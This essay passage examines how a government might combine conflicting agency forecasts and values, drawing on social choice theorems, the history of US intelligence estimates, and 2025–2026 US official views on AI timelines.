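A government may not notice the conflict until late. It could adopt the short timeline in a spring budget and the claim about military advantage in an autumn defence review, and consider an agreement only the following year. Pettit argues that such a group has to choose between following its members on each question and having consistent views. He adds that many groups choose consistency, which he thinks gives them minds of their own.

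The conflict can be sharper if an agreement also requires a third condition, that inspectors could catch cheating, which the military and the ministry believe and the service doubts. Each body then rejects one of the three conditions, so all three oppose an agreement, even though each condition has a two-to-one majority behind it. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, studies cases like this one. One remedy is to accept a condition only if more than two thirds of the members do. If all three conditions pass, fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three and favours the agreement. But this works only because the decision requires every condition to hold. Nehring shows that if a decision requires, say, at least two of four conditions, any rule that settles the conditions one by one can overturn a unanimous view, unless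 it makes one member a dictator.

Going back to probabilities does not remove the difficulty. In Nehring's example, two partners consider an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the events 90% and 10%, and the other 10% and 90%. Both therefore put the chance of success at 9%, just too low to invest. But if they average their estimates for each event, both events get 50%, the chance of success becomes 25%, and the investment looks excellent.

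Suppose two partners treat two events as independent and agree there is a 9% chance that both will happen, but disagree about which event is the likely one. A linear pool, which averages their probabilities for each of the four possible combinations of outcomes, keeps the 9% but implies that each event makes the other less likely, which neither partner believes. A geometric pool over the same combinations keeps the events independent but gives 25%. Two agencies that agree about the chance of a dangerous breakthrough for opposite reasons would face the same choice.

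### When the agencies also want different things

A government needs a timeline to act on, but how it acts also depends on its values. In Bayesian decision theory, a rational person has probabilities for what may happen and separate utilities (values) for the outcomes, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, asked whether a group can do the same. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. If all the members hold the same belief, the group must hold it too. The group must also never pick an option if all its members prefer another (the Pareto principle). Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets all these conditions, meaning that the group always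 adopts one particular member's probabilities, whatever the others think.

Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that letting the group's beliefs depend on its members' values as well as their beliefs does little to avoid the problem. He takes one fixed set of people who all maximise expected value and asks whether a group that also does so can respect their unanimous preferences. He does not require separate rules for beliefs and values, or a rule that works for every possible set of members.

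If the group must adopt every strict preference that all its members share, it ends up with one member's probabilities or one member's values. A stronger Pareto condition also requires the group to be indifferent when all its members are, and to favour an option that some members strictly prefer and nobody opposes. Usually, no group probabilities and values can meet this condition unless the members have identical probabilities or identical values.

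Mongin's theorem assumes some agreement, such as a pair of options that everyone ranks the same way, and enough disagreement that no member's opinions are a mixture of the others'. On the 2030 question alone, the military's 30% is a mixture of the service's 60% and the ministry's 5%. But no mixture of the service and the ministry reproduces the military's figures for all three periods, so the invented government isn't exempt from the theorem on this ground.

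A hypothetical treaty to slow AI development shows how combining estimates can go wrong. Two government bodies value the treaty relative to having no treaty. The intelligence service puts the probability of short timelines at 80%, and values the treaty at +10 if timelines are short and −5 if they are long. For the service, the treaty's expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7. The economic ministry puts the probability of short timelines at only 10%. It values the treaty at −10 if timelines are short, perhaps because the country would miss a boom, and at +2 if they are long, because the treaty would then earn goodwill at little sacrifice. For the ministry, the expected value is −0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = +0.8, so both bodies want the treaty.

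Their average belief is a 45% chance of short timelines, and their average values are 0 if timelines are short and −1.5 if they are long. The treaty is then worth 0.55 × (−1.5) = −0.825, so the merged government rejects a treaty that both its parts want.

Changing the weights can make the total for this treaty positive, but it doesn't fix the method. If the service's values count for 70% and the ministry's for 30%, the total rises to about +0.2. But suppose the service values a harsher treaty at +10 and −35, while the ministry's values stay the same. The service still expects +1 and the ministry +0.8, yet the merged government, using the same weights, values the treaty at −11.3.

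Mongin calls agreement of this kind spurious unanimity, because the parties agree on an action for conflicting reasons. In his example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some hope it will sweep away their old way of life, and the rest expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. He argues that an outsider can't justify the bridge by their agreement, because a preference counts only through the reasons behind it, and these reasons conflict. On the standard axioms, two people who have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices.

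In the treaty case, one of the two bodies will wish the government had not signed, whichever timeline turns out to be right. That seems a good reason to doubt that the government as a whole has grounds for signing. It is less clear that it should refuse, since each body is acting sensibly on its own beliefs and nobody objects.

Nehring thinks there is a strong case for respecting whatever people all want when they choose for themselves and bear the results. He thinks the case is weak when they share responsibility for getting a decision right, as judges do. Agencies that decide on a national treaty are closer to judges.

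### Ways out and their costs

As Mongin recounts, some writers responded to the impossibility by weakening the Pareto principle and others by giving up expected value as a standard for groups. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) makes the best-known proposal, which weakens the Pareto principle. Its example is two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each rates winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects at least 0.85 − 0.75 = +0.1 from fighting. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

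So they require the group to share its members' indifference between two options only when the members agree on the probabilities of each option's possible results. Under that condition a solution always exists, and the group's probabilities must be a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of their values. This account therefore permits the averaging that rejected the treaty. The weights can still be lopsided, since without further conditions the theorem allows one member to have all the weight.

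This is a serious drawback for AI policy, because the agencies disagree about the timeline itself. If a treaty's value depends on the timeline, the government need not favor it even when every agency does. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante propose a Pareto condition for cases where people almost agree on the probabilities, but estimates of 80% and 10% are much too far apart to qualify.

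Combining the estimates also requires knowing what each agency really believes, which its choices may not reveal. The intelligence service might actually give short timelines 50%, and value the treaty at +16 if they are short and −2 if they are long. Its expected value would still be 8 − 1 = +7. If its other values scale in the same way, it will make the same choices as a service that gives 80%. Yet averaging with the ministry now gives a 30% chance of short timelines and values of +3 and 0, so the treaty is worth +0.9 and the merged government signs. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) mentions the general problem that choices alone don't reveal beliefs unless one assumes that values don't depend on which state of the world is true.

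Dietrich's main objection to the linear solution is that, when new information arrives, the group's decision can depend on whether it pools probabilities before or after updating them. He gives the duellists a third possibility, that the second man has a better weapon, and changes their values so that the second man does not mind dying. With linear pooling, the group values the duel at −0.75. Then both men learn that neither has the better weapon. If the group updates its old probabilities by Bayes' rule, the duel is worth about +0.08 and the group should fight. If it pools the two men's updated probabilities instead, the duel is worth −0.19 and the group should not fight. Such a group can't stick to a plan, and someone who controls when it learns things can influence its decisions.

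Dietrich therefore requires the group to give the same answer in either order, and small changes of opinion to have small effects. He also keeps a very weak Pareto condition, which applies only if all the members assign the same probabilities to everything. With at least three possible states of the world, only one family of rules meets these conditions, and it pools values linearly and beliefs geometrically. For the treaty, the geometric pool of 80% and 10% is 40%, so the treaty is worth 0.6 × (−1.5) = −0.9 and the merged government still refuses it.

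Dietrich weakens the Pareto condition so far because people can also agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Two agencies might both think AI is near, one because it believes the companies have announced a breakthrough and are honest, the other because it believes they have denied one and are lying. Under Gilboa and colleagues' condition, the state would have to respect the agencies' shared preferences that depend on this belief. Under Dietrich's it would not, because his condition applies only when the agencies agree about everything, which would almost never happen in a real government.

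Dietrich's solution also has the weaknesses of geometric pooling, including its sensitivity to how one divides up the future. He replies that an ideally rational group would work with one fixed list of possibilities, as detailed as its information allows. He adds that in practice even linear pooling has this problem, because people's own probabilities shift when someone draws their attention to new possibilities. He also conjectures that a group satisfying both his updating requirement and Gilboa and colleagues' Pareto condition would have to take its beliefs from a single member.

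Dropping the requirement that the group maximize expected value does not help much. Dietrich cites a 2006 result by Chambers and Hayashi that fully respecting unanimity conflicts even with far weaker standards of consistency.

A hierarchy avoids these theorems by accepting a dictator. If the leader's probability is by definition the state's, the state has one timeline and can update it in the ordinary way, however much the agencies disagree. But the government can still go against unanimous preferences if the leader settles only the beliefs. Suppose she adopts the intelligence service's 80% but gives equal weight to both bodies' values, which average 0 and −1.5. The treaty is then worth 0.2 × (−1.5) = −0.3, so the government refuses a treaty that both bodies want. With the ministry's 10%, the treaty is worth −1.35. To be sure of following unanimous preferences, the leader has to use one body's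 beliefs and values together, or count as a member of the group and decide by her own beliefs and values. In the second case, she can refuse the treaty without violating the Pareto principle, because her objection means the group isn't unanimous.

The drawback is that the state wastes what the agencies know. The leader can waste less by treating their estimates as evidence and updating her own, which Dietrich and List call supra-Bayesian pooling. Mongin's observer does this when he works out that both balls were white. But he knows the proportions in the urn and exactly what each person could see. A leader would need to know how reliable each agency is and how much of their evidence overlaps, and she would have to guess how far each has distorted its estimate to influence her.

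## How do governments settle on an estimate when their agencies disagree?

A leader who wants to use her agencies' estimates as evidence must collect them and find out which ones rest on the same reports. The United States does this by drafting a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgment that the intelligence agencies issue jointly and in which any of them can record a dissent. Since 1993 the government has declassified more than 450 estimates on the Soviet Union and international communism, according to the CIA's *Assessing the Soviet Threat*, so outsiders can compare forecasts with outcomes. Agencies trying to predict when a rival would have a new weapon faced much the same problem as agencies trying to predict when a rival will have advanced AI.

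### The first Soviet bomb

The procedure grew out of a failure to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, signed an estimate that gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even remotely possible and mid-1953 as the most probable (Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). State Department, army and air force intelligence agreed, as did the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb programme. A year later, in the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), the agencies still thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date, but moved it to mid-1951 if Soviet reactors all used heavy water.

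The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, using plutonium from a graphite reactor, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts. The agencies' most probable date, mid-1953, was nearly four years too late, and their earliest possible date was about ten months too late. CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date three days before President Truman announced the test, according to the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified documents at George Washington University.

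No agency dissented from the 1948 estimate, but their agreement added little confidence. According to the estimate, it was impossible to determine the Soviets' own schedule, and the agencies were all relying on the same limited evidence.

Before the test, officials based policy on the mid-1953 date because nobody offered another. After the test proved that date wrong, officials wrote NSC 68, an April 1950 policy paper that called for massive military spending. It included a joint projection that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954, and the government adopted 1954 as a planning assumption, the date by which American forces had to be ready.

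### From first draft to footnote

Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the CIA office that missed the bomb had cut itself off from almost the whole defence and foreign policy establishment. The CIA abolished that office in late 1950 and set up a new one to write estimates with the other agencies. The procedure has changed since, but its main steps have stayed the same. Someone in the White House, Congress, the armed forces or the agencies asks for an estimate. A national intelligence officer, a senior specialist on a region or subject, sets out the questions and oversees a draft. Representatives of the agencies then go through the draft together, often line by line. Finally, the heads of the agencies review it, and the Director of National Intelligence (before 2005, the CIA director) approves it.

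An agency that cannot accept a passage may record its own view. For decades these dissents appeared in footnotes, but newer estimates often put them in the main text. The estimate is the director's, so he doesn't need a majority of the agencies to agree, and nobody averages their numbers.

Drafters look for wording that everyone can sign, and such wording can hide disagreement. Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates office for most of the 1950s and 1960s, described a 1951 estimate in which the agencies agreed that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65–35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

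American agencies now use a standard scale on which "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance. This is an improvement, but "likely" can still describe estimates on either side of the 68% chance of arrival by 2030 at which restraint broke down in one version of the race game.

No law requires a president to believe an estimate or act on it, and he can seek another one. In 1976 the CIA director, George H. W. Bush, let Team B, a panel of outside hard-liners, write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic aims, which was much more alarming than the agencies' own. Ignoring an estimate gets harder once the public has read it. In late 2007 the government published the finding that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003, and President George W. Bush later wrote that this had tied his hands on military action.

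### The missile gap

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In August 1958 the agencies projected 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists began to speak of a "missile gap".

In an August 1960 estimate, American agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have on launchers by mid-1961. The CIA director expected 150, air force intelligence expected 200, and the army and navy expected 50. The pattern is suspicious because the air force ran most of the American missile and bomber forces and would gain most from a large Soviet threat, while the army and navy competed with it for money.

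Photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites settled most of the argument. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the air force dissented in a footnote, estimating about 50. The Soviet Union had about four. The army and navy had made the closest estimate in 1960, but it was still too high by a factor of about twelve.

The agencies forecast the first missiles much better. These went on duty around the end of 1959, only months after the window the agencies had given in 1957. The analysts were wrong about what happened next, partly because they assumed Soviet leaders would choose to build whatever Soviet factories could build. Someone estimating when a rival will develop AI could make the same mistake by correctly forecasting the rival's first system with a given ability, then assuming the rival will deploy it everywhere within a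 year or two.

None of these figures directly determined policy. President Eisenhower, who had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes, doubted the high numbers and refused a crash build-up. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no gap, but the next month Kennedy still asked Congress to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missiles.

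### Iraq, 2002

In September 2002 Democratic senators asked for an estimate on Iraq's weapons. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks, though such estimates usually take months. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade. They expected one between 2007 and 2009 if Iraq had to make its own weapons-grade material, and thought it could have one within several months to a year if it obtained the material abroad.

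The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It found no compelling evidence that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons, so it refused to "project a timeline" for work it did not see happening. The Department of Energy agreed with the majority that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, but on other grounds. Its experts doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying, the majority's main evidence, were for enriching uranium.

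After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. The State Department's bureau was right, but none of the pooling rules could have used its answer as it stood, because the bureau denied that the evidence supported any date. Recording this answer as "after 2009" would have misrepresented it.

Officials cited the majority's figure in public, although the estimate hardly determined the policy. Vice President Dick Cheney had said in August, before anyone requested the estimate, that Saddam Hussein would acquire nuclear weapons fairly soon. In October, the CIA published an unclassified paper that stated, "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons." The classified text showed that this was false. Foreign governments that read only the public paper would have seen the American state as more united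 than it was.

### Iran, 2025

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its Supreme Leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. Israel attacked Iran in June. On 17 June, when reporters reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said, "I don't care what she said," and that he thought Iran had been very close to a weapon. Three days later he said she was wrong. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish assembling one, and that the press had taken her testimony out of context. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites that weekend.

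Some of this conflict arose because the statements referred to different milestones. "Not building a weapon" describes a decision that Iran had not taken, while "weeks to months" describes how long the work would take after that decision. CNN reported that same week that American analysts thought Iran was up to three years from being able to make a weapon and deliver it to a target, which is a later milestone. One analyst could hold all these views at once. But Trump rejected the agencies' judgment rather than clarifying it, and the bombers acted on his judgment.

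The estimates can't be checked against an outcome, because the bombing changed what they forecast. Forecasts about a rival's AI would have the same problem if a government acted on them by cutting off chips or sabotaging data centres. If the AI then arrived late, those who had forecast an early date could say the action worked, and the others could say the AI was never going to arrive early.

### Does an official's seat decide what he believes?

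The missile estimates of 1960 seem to illustrate the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", which the political scientist Graham Allison made famous in his 1969 article on the Cuban missile crisis. His bureaucratic politics model treats a government's decision as the result of bargaining among officials, who each tend to favour what suits their own organisation. On this account, diplomats usually recommend diplomacy and defence officials recommend force.

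Stephen Krasner replied in 1972 that access to the president is the most important channel of influence in government, and that the president largely decides who has it. Robert Art objected in 1973 that on major questions an official's post is a poor guide to his views. In a 1992 critique of Allison's models, Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond stressed that a president outranks his advisers and can pick people who already agree with him. If these critics are right, agencies may disagree openly while the president's own expectations decide the outcome. The Iran case fits this view better than Allison's.

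The critics' strongest point is that presidents can dismiss advisers who mislead them. That power matters most when the president is paying attention, as he does in a crisis. Many officials handle a forecast of Soviet missile numbers three years ahead before it reaches him, and Allison's claim may well describe those officials better than it describes the president's inner circle.

In 2022, Robert Schub tested both sides of the dispute using records of what advisers told American presidents. He collected the minutes of meetings the president attended and the memos the president received on 61 occasions, from Eisenhower's presidency through Carter's, when the president considered using force. These records gave him 5,404 statements by 176 people, whom he grouped into the State Department, the CIA, the White House and National Security Council staff, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the rest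 of the Defense Department.

To measure what the advisers talked about, Schub hand-sorted 475 passages into military ones (an adversary's forces, their quality and location) and political ones (its domestic politics, its resolve, and the difficulty of turning victory into a settlement). A research assistant who sorted the same passages agreed on 82% of them. Schub then used the passages to train a simple statistical classifier to recognize the words that marked each kind. It sorted 88% of them correctly in tests, and he used it to score everything else. To measure uncertainty, he counted words from a standard list of 96, including "approximately" and "unpredictable". He judged by hand whether State or the civilians at Defense took the more aggressive line in each crisis. A machine could not have classified policy advice this way because, for example, sending ground troops is the cautious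 option when others propose nuclear weapons.

State Department officials talked more about politics, as expected. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, State's advice scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is wholly political, and the Pentagon's averaged 0.35. The difference between State and all other advisers was weaker when advice was coded simply as political or military, and it was not statistically significant when Schub compared advisers only within the same crisis. It was significant again when he compared State with the Pentagon alone.

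Schub also found that State officials expressed about 12% more uncertainty than the rest, a gap of about 6 words in every 1,000. The margin of error was 11 points, so the result is barely distinguishable from zero. The gap was about 38% when he compared State on political matters with the Pentagon on military ones. During the Dominican crisis of 1965, defence officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, while a State official warned that the loyalty of troops outside the capital was uncertain. Schub thinks the subject matter is the main cause, because a government can't observe resolve the way it can photograph missiles.

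State and the Pentagon's civilians took much the same policy position in nearly half of the crises. The Pentagon's civilians were more aggressive in 30% and State in 25%, a difference that could easily be chance. This counts against Allison's view of crises, but Schub warns that self-interest may matter more outside crises and at lower levels of government, where agencies write most long-range estimates. He did not check whether the advisers were right or how presidents combined what they heard.

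Analysts can count a rival's chips and data centres with some confidence, but have much less to go on when they judge whether its leaders have decided on a crash AI programme. If Schub's pattern holds, a president who listens mostly to defence officials will hear a narrower range of dates than the evidence supports. Schub argues that the Bush administration misjudged post-war Iraq partly because Bush had sidelined the State Department.

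### How a biased agency can cause a war

Schub assumes that advisers mostly report honestly because presidents can watch and punish them. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021), a preliminary draft, models what happens when they don't. The leaders of two states, A and B, bargain over a prize worth 1. A's leader offers B a share, and if B refuses, they fight. A's strength is high, medium or nil, which A's intelligence agency knows but its leader does not. The agency values victory more than the leader does, so it prefers a war to the peaceful deal that a strong or medium A would get.

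Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.75 if strong, 0.5 if medium and 0 if its strength is nil, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B expects 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 from fighting a strong A, so a strong A can offer B 0.15 and keep 0.85. A medium A has to offer 0.4 and keeps 0.6. If A's agency reports truthfully, the leader makes the right offer and there is no war. But if the agency values victory at 1.5, it has a reason to lie when A is medium, because it expects 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.65 from war and only 0.6 from the deal. It reports "strong", the leader offers 0.15, and B refuses and fights.

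The leader knows that the agency does this, so she takes "strong" to mean "strong or medium". She may still do best by trusting it. If the two are equally likely, the low offer gives her 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.625 on average, while the safe offer of 0.4 gives her 0.6. She therefore makes the low offer, and half of the time she gets a war that she would have avoided with full information. The agency still tells the truth when A's strength is nil, since it does not want a war that A is certain to lose. Davis shows that if the agency shares the leader's preferences, there is an equilibrium in which it always tells the truth and peace always follows.

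In Davis's model, B knows A's strength better than A's leader does. Davis admits that this is implausible and uses it to show that a leader's ignorance about her own side can cause a war even when neither side is ignorant about its rival. The same kind of ignorance could arise in more ordinary cases. An agency that would gain from a crash AI programme could report "soon" whenever its evidence points to an early or middling date, and the leader would learn only that the date was not late. A dissenting footnote from an agency with different interests would help her, which is a good argument for keeping dissents visible.

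Davis also offers a speculative reading of Trump's first term, when Trump often ignored intelligence briefings and many of his senior advisers disagreed with his foreign policy. A leader in that position has some reason to discount what he hears, because advisers with different goals have less reason to inform him honestly. Trump's dismissal of Gabbard's testimony could have been strategic for the same reason. But she was his own appointee, and a leader who distrusts even the advisers he chose has few other sources for a better estimate.

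### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has used an exercise to explore how a group of senior advisers might handle intelligence about a rival's AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs, in which players advise the president. In the first turn, intelligence agencies tell them that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it claims amounts to AGI.

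*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the exercises in this series last two hours and have ten to sixteen players, whom RAND chooses for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Six runs would have involved 60 to 96 people if nobody played twice. Girven, a member of the RAND team, says players across the whole series included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The series had reached 52 sessions over nine scenarios.

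The players saw that they had to judge whether the technical claims were true, including the claim implicit in China's 12-month schedule. The schedule was a target, so a player could believe all the intelligence and still expect the programme to take ten years. Similarly, if the CIA had discovered a Soviet target date in 1948, it still would not have known when the bomb would work.

The groups in the exercise do not seem to have settled on one estimate. Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left, which Predd and colleagues trace to how each player defined AGI. A player who accepted the company's threshold would have had to conclude that AGI had already arrived, while one with a more demanding definition could read the same announcement and think there were years left to prepare. The players did not have to resolve this disagreement because their task was to make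 a recommendation to the president, not to estimate a probability.

The players also disagreed because they held different values. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The players agreed more on practical steps. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

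Players who already believed in such an advantage recommended the most aggressive responses, which would mean bypassing the government's usual processes. Those processes presumably include weeks or months of drafting, when another agency could put its doubts in a footnote.

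## Do the parts of the United States government expect the same thing?

The players in RAND's exercise could advise the president without agreeing on when AGI would arrive, and American officials have mostly done the same in public. In 2025 and 2026 they bought AI, regulated it a little and fought over who should test it, but they seldom predicted when it would reach a specific milestone. The forecasts they did make were usually one person's own. Some of these forecasts conflict, but most of the government's public disputes over AI were about authority.

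### The White House

In March 2025 the New York Times published an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI until that January, under the headline *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Buchanan disliked the term AGI but expected systems that fit it within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. The headline presented one former adviser's forecast as something the whole government knew.

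Trump's advisers were more sceptical. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had been wrong. He argued that the best models were bunching together, whereas the theory was that one would improve itself and leave the others behind. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and thought that events had effectively disproved it. Neither man gave a date, and "imminent" is vague, but someone who shared Buchanan's forecast would be unlikely to talk this way, so this looks like a real disagreement about timing. GPT-5 may have changed some minds, but the White House's apparent forecast also changed because an election had replaced the people who worked there.

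Trump's own expectations are harder to determine. According to CBN News' *'Gambling with Our Lives'*, he said in September 2026 that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", and he opposed slowing down because China might benefit. He may have meant that machines will not surpass people, or that they will without terrible consequences. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and thinks it will be easy to control could have said the same thing.

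### The intelligence agencies and the Pentagon

In their 2025 annual threat assessment, the intelligence agencies jointly judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. In March 2026 they again ranked China as the strongest competitor in AI. The 2030 date is part of the goal they attributed to China, not a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. China could reach that goal without anybody having built AGI.

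Their spending does not imply a precise timeline either. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times report that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips so that the spy agencies could make full use of the latest models, which needed more computing power than many experts had anticipated. The purchase shows that the agencies want to use current AI much more heavily. Chips that wear out or become obsolete in several years are worth buying for that purpose whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2045.

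The Pentagon is planning for AI models that go out of date quickly. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. In May the department announced agreements to put eight AI companies' systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Three months later the department was still struggling to keep up with models whose powers multiply within months, according to a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

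Pentagon officials also think they already depend on AI. The department had quarrelled with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over whether the military could use them for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes Defence Undersecretary Emil Michael as saying in March that the Pentagon had realised it was "dependent on this one provider". None of this requires a forecast of AGI, since a general can want every new model within a month and still doubt that any will match a capable staff officer before 2040.

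The Pentagon's AI office is now called the Super Intelligence Office, under a renaming order from Trump. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's head said existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. The office has since removed most of its officials' names from its website, and the Pentagon would not confirm who runs Maven, its main AI platform for command and intelligence. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell whose expectations count there.

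### The steering committee

Congress has asked the Pentagon for something closer to a timeline. The annual defence act for fiscal 2026 creates an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" of senior Pentagon leaders to study what AGI and other advanced AI would mean for the military, according to DefenseScoop's report on the compromise text, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The committee's tasks include analysing how technologies that could lead to AGI are likely to develop over several time horizons. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* requires the deputy secretary of defence to report the findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

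Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many meant to speed up the military's use of AI. They describe the committee as the body where senior officials will make policy on evaluating advanced systems. A separate Senate bill, summarised on the unofficial site Congress Docket, would have named it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Its members would have included the undersecretary for intelligence, the comptroller (who runs the budget) and the vice chiefs of the services. Members of a committee like that would at least have to hear the department's different expectations together.

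The committee may not produce a forecast, because the law asks for findings and several scenarios without probabilities could satisfy it. The public may also see less than Congress does, since the deputy secretary can put material in a classified annex. The unclassified part could then show less disagreement than the full report, as happened with the 2002 paper on Iraq's weapons. Any forecast would be the Pentagon's and would not bind the Treasury or the intelligence agencies outside the department.

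The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027. Lawmakers routinely put expiry dates on committees, so the date is little evidence that Congress expects the question to be settled by then.

### Congress and its China commission

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study that argues for much tighter security around AI laboratories, treats the recommendation as part of a growing call for government involvement. The commission recommended multi-year contracts but gave no date for AGI. A year later it did set a date for quantum computing, urging Congress to adopt a goal of leading the field by 2030. A member who expected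 AGI in 2027 could have supported the race to AGI, and so could one who gave AGI a 10% chance by 2035 and saw the race as insurance.

In mid-2025, most members of Congress apparently did not believe companies that said they were building superintelligence. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from an unnamed policy adviser quoted in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies by campaigners against building superintelligence. Still, the public statements of senior members changed a good deal over the following year. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that the country needed safeguards against "an out-of-control AGI", while Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted to slow development down. A politician who worries about out-of-control AGI presumably thinks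 it is possible, but could expect it at any time from next year to the end of the century.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a ban on artificial superintelligence, comes closer to naming a date. In November 2026 she argued that action "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. That is a deadline for legislation, and she could have chosen it because she expects superintelligence soon, because she thinks a ban would take years to enforce, or because she wants a bill passed quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said the same year that superintelligence "could soon become a reality", but he did not define "soon".

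Sanders's staff on the Senate health, education and labour committee had been bolder about jobs. In October 2025 they estimated, by asking ChatGPT about the tasks in each occupation, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, warned that unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25% within two or three years. Both forecasts have a date and a measurable outcome, unlike anything the security agencies have published. They may still be poor forecasts, particularly the first, because it relies on a language model's answers.

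### The economists' numbers

Government economists have to forecast growth over the next decade, because tax revenue and interest rates depend on it. In its February 2026 outlook, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, expected AI to add about a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. That would leave output about 1% higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be.

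The CBO could give AGI a sizeable chance of arriving within ten years and still publish this figure, because it tries to place its projections in the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Suppose an economist there sees a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and raises output in 2036 by 30%, and an 80% chance that ordinary AI raises it by 1%. Her average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.8%, but her median is 1%. If she reports the median, her forecast will be the same as that of a colleague who thinks AGI is impossible, and it will stay the same until her probability of AGI passes one half.

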